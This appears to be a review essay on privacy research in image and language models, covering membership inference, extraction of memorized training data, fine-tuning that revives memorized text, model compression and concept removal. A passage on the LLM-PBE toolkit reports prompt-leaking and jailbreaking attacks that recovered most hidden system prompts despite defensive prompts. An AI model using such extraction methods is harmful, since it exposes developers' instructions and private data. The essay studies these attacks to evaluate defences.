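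Better tests than SecMI now exist. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, check whether nudging the model's prediction toward the one it makes for a different caption would reduce its error. The nudge helps less on pictures the model trained on. Their test is still weak on pre-training data, with an AUC of 0.602 against 0.512 for SecMI, using matched LAION data and Stable Diffusion v1.5. On pictures used to fine-tune a larger model, SD-XL, its AUC was 0.978 against 0.515 for SecMI, so an auditor relying on SecMI would miss nearly all of that leakage.

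The extraction results are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on the choice of non-members, but they have other weaknesses. Li and colleagues define a near-copy as a picture within a distance of 0.1 of a training picture, but the caption to their main results uses 0.15, which could admit more matches. They also don't report how many generated pictures came equally close to photographs of the same person outside the training set. With at least 50,000 training pictures to match against, some matches could be coincidences, and that count would show how many.

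Celebrities are also an imperfect stand-in for private people. The procedure starts by having the model generate a picture of a person from their name, which it probably cannot do for someone who appears in only a few training pictures.

No one appears to have published a replication on a newer image model. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) runs membership tests on newer systems, using matched data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and commercial generators, including those of OpenAI and Google, but it does not repeat the fine-tuning experiment. There is some reason to expect less extraction from newer models, since *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that exact memorization is much rarer in those whose developers removed duplicates from the training data.

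### Fine-tuning and memorized text

Studies of language models show that fine-tuning can either suppress or revive memorized text. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned StarCoder2-15B, a model for writing code, on 20,000 new Java files. The share of pre-training samples they could extract fell from 54.9% to 23.5%, as is usually expected.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a different pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on text containing email addresses. Some addresses could not be extracted soon after the model saw them but could be extracted after it had trained on other text. These made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses. The later text often contained the same names. When Borkar and colleagues removed the overlapping text and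 repeated that part of the training, only 10 of 177 such addresses could still be extracted.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. In one experiment, they trained the models only on Haruki Murakami's books and then gave them summaries of passages by other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a test book. Afterwards, the longest exact passage from any of the models was over 460 words.

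Liu and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall in a matching run of at least five words in any of 100 attempts per passage. Coverage reached up to 92.0% for the base Llama-3.1-405B model. It was between 10.5% and 24.5% for the version Meta trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the coverage measure is invalid. Five-word matches are often coincidences, and researchers normally require about 37 words. The summaries also supply names, events and sometimes phrases from the passage, so a capable model could produce short matches without having memorized anything.

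The lengths of the matches largely support the first objection. In the tests on other authors' books, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Liu and colleagues compared each book with text the models wrote for unrelated books, and estimate that chance alone gives about 11% coverage. That comparison doesn't answer the second objection, because summaries of an unrelated book don't contain the right names and events. The control Cooper suggested, running the whole procedure on books published after the model was trained, would answer it.

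Cooper accepts that the long passages are real and that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text. For a few famous books, the effect is very large. In GPT-4o's output, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The average coverage figures are much harder to interpret.

The type of fine-tuning data seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies. Fine-tuning on overlapping names led models to reproduce memorized email addresses, and fine-tuning on real novels led them to reproduce text from other novels. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on machine-written stories, the longest passage it reproduced exactly from *The Handmaid's Tale* was 18 words, the same as before. This resembles the image results, in which fine-tuning on unrelated pictures did not bring out any memorized images.

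Two other studies suggest why memorized material can return. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning quickly stopped small models from using certain grammar rules, but their internal representations of those rules faded much more slowly. A model may therefore retain recoverable material that it no longer produces. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's own text prevents forgetting as well as its real pre-training data does. This fits the finding that an image generator's own pictures worked nearly as well as its real training pictures.

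The parallel with language models is only partial. Companies train chatbots not to recite books, and fine-tuning may simply undo that training, but Stable Diffusion v1-1 had no comparable training.

### Defences and their cost

Li and colleagues propose three defences but test none of them. The first is to pre-train the model with differential privacy (DP). Any DP guarantee would also cover a model fine-tuned on its own output, because processing the output of a DP procedure cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that DP-SGD, the usual method, weakened membership attacks but lowered image quality. Li and colleagues also note that DP-SGD is hard to scale to large generators.

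Differential privacy (DP) protects one record at a time, so a person with thousands of pictures in the training set would get almost no protection, and a picture that appears more than once would get less than a picture that appears only once. Removing duplicates is therefore worthwhile with or without DP.

Their second proposal is to pre-train on public pictures and then fine-tune on the private ones with DP. This adds noise only during fine-tuning, which is a smaller stage of training, but the publisher has to know which pictures are private, and that is difficult with a web collection as large as LAION.

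The third is a fine-tuning service with safeguards against misuse. Screening uploads would be hard because ordinary DreamBooth customers also upload sets of pictures of one person. Blocking AI-generated uploads would not be enough, since real photographs also led to 12.1 extractions per person. Fine-tuning can even bring back concepts that developers had removed from an image model.

The service could instead compare each generated picture with the training set and withhold near-copies. Google does something similar for text. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini often returned an empty response with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. Such a filter takes computing time on every request, and anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can leave it out.

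A fine-tuning service also has to protect its customers' pictures. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* reports extracting about 20% of the fine-tuning pictures in most cases. For this risk, the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists SMP-LoRA, a modified form of LoRA that, on Stable Diffusion v1.5, protected information about whether a picture was in the training set while keeping image quality high.

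## Privacy within the group's wider work on trustworthy models

Before releasing a language model, a company needs to check whether the model might reveal its original training text, the records used to fine-tune it, or secret instructions in its prompt. In *LLM-PBE*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) built a toolkit that tests for all three kinds of leak. LLM-PBE's lead author, Qinbin Li of Berkeley, is not the Li who led Shake to Leak. Hong, Wang and Bo Li are among the 13 authors.

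### Testing a language model for leakage

The toolkit covers pre-training, fine-tuning and use with a custom prompt. It runs four kinds of test: data extraction, membership inference, prompt leaking (getting the model to print its hidden instructions) and jailbreaking (getting past its training to refuse certain requests). It also includes four defenses: scrubbing, which removes names and other personal details from the data before training; unlearning, which trains a finished model further to make it forget particular records; differential privacy (DP); and defensive prompts, which tell the model to keep its instructions secret.

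Most of the tests only query the model, so they need about as much memory as ordinary use, 28 GB for Llama-2 7B. The toolkit leaves out membership attacks that train many comparison models, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible for large language models. Hayes and colleagues later showed that such attacks can do better than chance even on pre-training data, so passing the toolkit's weaker membership tests gives only modest reassurance.

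To study model size, Li and colleagues used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. That text includes emails from the energy company Enron. Larger models completed more of the real email addresses, and their extraction rate rose faster with size than their accuracy on a set of science questions. The rate for invented addresses in the same format was zero in most cases, so the models had memorized the real addresses and were not just guessing well. Among Llama-2 models, the extraction rate rose only modestly, from 3.5% at 7 billion parameters to 4.6% at 70 billion.

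Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, treats the link between size and memorization as well established. But an average of 4.6% can hide the worst cases. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, cite researchers who argue that testers should look for the passages a model is most likely to have memorized.

In their introduction, Li and colleagues urge developers to focus on private details at the beginnings of sentences, but their experiment contradicts this advice. From Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on European Court of Human Rights cases, they extracted 24.4% of locations near the end of a text and only 7.7% of those near the front. Dates followed the same pattern, while names leaked most from the middle. Li and colleagues suspect that the model pays more attention to details at the end. A simpler explanation is that the attacker prompts the model with the text preceding the detail,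 so later details come with longer prompts, which make extraction easier. Developers should protect private details wherever they occur.

Newer models seemed to leak less. Li and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5 from March, June and November 2023 and found that the risk fell over time, though more and more slowly. Across companies, Claude 2.1 output 0.42% of the Enron addresses, the November GPT-3.5 3.39% and Llama-2 70B Chat 4.59%. These figures measure what a model outputs when asked, and a developer can lower them by training it to refuse, without removing anything it has memorized. Liu and colleagues still extracted long passages of books from GPT-4o, which is newer than all of these models, after fine-tuning it.

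Newer models were also much better at guessing personal facts from what people write. Li and colleagues gave several Claude models comments by fictional people and asked for attributes such as age and occupation. Claude 2.1 guessed 35.4% of them correctly within three tries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed 87.1%. Careful handling of training data can't prevent this, because the information comes from the user's own text.

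Hidden prompts leaked far more readily than training data. Li and colleagues tried several attacks on each prompt and, counting the best result, recovered a close match for 80.7% of prompts from GPT-4 and 83.0% from Llama-2 70B Chat. The figure for the smaller Llama-2 7B Chat was 56.7%, perhaps because it is worse at following instructions, including an attacker's. Defensive prompts did little to help, and the best of five lowered GPT-4's figure only to 79.3%. Li and colleagues suggest limiting the harm by using a method such as DP-OPT to write prompts that reveal little about private records. Prompt theft was still a concern in 2025, when Du and colleagues described similar attacks on private databases that a model searches for its answers.

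For fine-tuning data, differential privacy did best by a wide margin. These are the results for Llama-2 7B after four passes over the court cases. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Defense | Perplexity | AUC across four membership attacks | Extraction success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.53 | 0.95–0.98 | 24.2% |
| Scrubbing | 14.01 | 0.74–0.87 | 4.0% |
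| DP with epsilon 8 | 8.02 | 0.49–0.51 | 3.2% |

Differential privacy reduced the membership attacks to chance level and raised perplexity only slightly, while scrubbing nearly doubled perplexity and left the attacks fairly strong. Measured leakage was again far below what an epsilon of 8 allows.

In their introduction, Li and colleagues say that DP is particularly promising with efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA. Their description of this test does not mention such a method, and the results include no comparison with full fine-tuning. Hanke and colleagues' results with private LoRA support the claim better. Du and colleagues say that LoRA leaks less than full fine-tuning even without DP, but they warn that stronger attacks may overcome this advantage. They also confirm that membership attacks work much better on fine-tuning data than on pre-training data, which a model typically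 sees only once.

### Compressing a model

A company may test a model and then release a smaller version of it. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) examined two ways of shrinking a model after training. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, and pruning deletes some of them. They started with the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. Two quantization methods (AWQ and GPTQ) cut the weights from 16 bits to 8, and three pruning methods deleted two of every four weights.

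They then scored each model from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness. The privacy score combines three tests: whether the model reveals Enron email addresses, whether it repeats personal details from earlier in a conversation, and whether it recognizes words and events that call for discretion. The table shows how each model's privacy score differs from the original model's, with a plus sign for better privacy. The last row is for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that its developers trained separately.

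| Smaller version | Llama 2 Chat | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit AWQ | +0.6 | −0.8 | +1.8 |
| 8-bit GPTQ | −0.1 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Magnitude pruning | −6.3 | −14.2 | +10.1 |
| SparseGPT pruning | −7.2 | −13.6 | +5.3 |
| Wanda pruning | −14.7 | −10.5 | +3.9 |
| Separate 7B model | +3.3 | −4.6 | +23.0 |

Quantization to 8 bits made almost no difference to privacy. An abstract of *Decoding Compressed Trust* on Hong's website lists privacy among the qualities that moderate quantization can improve, but the version published at the ICML conference lists ethics instead, a change that the 8-bit scores support.

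Pruning hurt privacy in both chat models but improved it in the base Llama 2, which had no chat training. One possible reason is that the score counts a refusal as safe, and pruning may damage refusal training, which the base model never had. The base model also lost 18 to 26 points on a general knowledge test, so it may have leaked less partly because it had become less capable.

At 3 or 4 bits, the overall privacy score becomes misleading because it can hide opposite changes in different kinds of privacy risk. The 4-bit versions of Llama 2 Chat scored within 5 points of the original on privacy. But low-precision models quantized with AWQ leaked about 10% more personal details while getting better at recognizing private words and events. Those quantized with GPTQ leaked fewer details but got worse at recognizing private words and events. Hong and colleagues also found that quantized models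 were about as safe as the original in most cases when tested for leaks of memorized training data.

Sasi tested memorization more directly, using passages that the full-precision Pythia models were known to reproduce. The test gives the model the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and counts a success only if the model produces the other 32 exactly. At one billion parameters, the 4-bit model succeeded 72% as often as the 16-bit one, while its perplexity was only about 4% higher. Quantization reduced recall of memorized text more than it reduced general ability, but the model could still reproduce most of the passages.

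Sasi concludes that a larger share of memorized text survives compression in larger models, but the evidence is thin. The share was 39% at 160 million parameters, 27% at 410 million and 72% at a billion, so only the largest model supports the trend. The advice that a company should run its extraction tests on the compressed version it plans to release is sound either way.

*Decomposed Trust* (2026) studies a third way to compress a model, replacing each large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. It reports that this preserved the privacy of training data but weakened the protection of personal details in conversations. This result resembles the low-precision AWQ result and is a good reason to report the two kinds of leakage separately.

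### Removing a concept from an image model

A person whose face an image generator can reproduce may want it removed, and retraining the model without their pictures is very expensive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, offer a quick alternative for Stable Diffusion that takes as little as 30 seconds. (The Wang in that name is Kai Wang, but Zhangyang Wang is also an author.)

The method works on cross-attention, the part of the network that connects the prompt to the picture. For each word, cross-attention produces a map of how strongly the word influences each part of the image. To remove Elon Musk, the program takes a few pictures of him, adds noise, and runs the network on them with a prompt containing his name. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the maps for the name, minimizing

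$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{a\in A}\lVert a^{[n]}\rVert^2,$$

where *A* is the set of attention maps and *n* marks the position of the name in the prompt. After about 35 such steps, "a photo of Elon Musk" produces someone else. If a concept is hard to put into words, the program can first use Textual Inversion to find a string of numbers that represents it. Adjusting only the cross-attention layers worked better than adjusting the whole denoising network, which sometimes broke down before it had forgotten the concept.

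Zhang and colleagues define forgetting as separating the prompt from the picture, and distinguish it from machine unlearning, which aims to delete particular data. By their definition, the method can succeed even if the network keeps what it learned from the training pictures. Other inputs, such as those Textual Inversion found in Shake to Leak, may still produce near-copies after the link to a name is weakened.

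Zhang and colleagues object to the simpler method of blocking a concept's name in the prompt, because a user can still recover the concept by inversion, so the model has forgotten nothing. Their own score also relies on inversion. They use Textual Inversion to find the numbers that best represent pictures of Musk, then measure how similar these are to the model's representation of his name. The similarity fell from 0.943 to 0.848 for Musk and from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh. Without the score of a model that never saw Musk, it is hard to tell how much forgetting 0.848 represents. The score also doesn't show whether the recovered numbers can still generate his face, which is what an attacker would try to do.

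Later evidence suggests that removal often doesn't last. *Unstable Unlearning* found that fine-tuning can undo it in image models, and Sasi cites a 2024 study in which quantizing a language model after unlearning restored knowledge that had supposedly been removed. Both results suggest checking a model again after every later change, though neither comes from a test of Forget-Me-Not itself. Before claiming that the training pictures are gone, a publisher would need to run extraction and membership tests on them, using inputs other than the person's name.

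### Wang's research agenda

Privacy is a small part of Wang's research. His lab, the VITA Group, states on its website that its mission is to "leverage, understand and expand the role of low dimensionality" in machine learning and optimization. Low dimensionality means that a few numbers can often capture most of what matters in a very large model or dataset. LoRA's small added matrices rely on this. The lab describes efficiency and trust in language models as areas the mission affects. It lists DP-OPT under optimization, as an example of improving a language model without access to its internals.

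Texas ECE's more recent profile, *Atlas Wang*, puts more weight on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, such as logic, and still lists trustworthiness as a goal. Wang has been on leave from the university since May 2024 to direct research at the trading firm XTX Markets. The profile also lists a best-paper finalist award from the 2024 VLDB database conference, probably for LLM-PBE, which appeared in that conference's proceedings.

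Some of the group's funding is explicitly for trustworthy AI. Schmidt Sciences' page *Zhangyang “Atlas” Wang* lists him as a grantee in its Science of Trustworthy AI program but doesn't name a project. Shake to Leak acknowledges Good Systems, UT Austin's program on ethical AI.

None of these three profiles mentions privacy. The papers give plenty of advice on it, but LLM-PBE has 13 authors and Decoding Compressed Trust has 15, so their recommendations are not evidence of Wang's personal views. Hong, who led DP-OPT and Decoding Compressed Trust, lists human-centered AI and healthcare as a research interest, and private records are hard to avoid in healthcare.

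In 2025 Jianing Zhu, a postdoctoral researcher working with Wang, won an award for trustworthy AI at a NeurIPS workshop. Texas ECE's announcement, *Postdoc Jianing Zhu Receives 2025 TrustAI Rising Star Award*, describes research on robustness, reliability and transparency but does not mention privacy.
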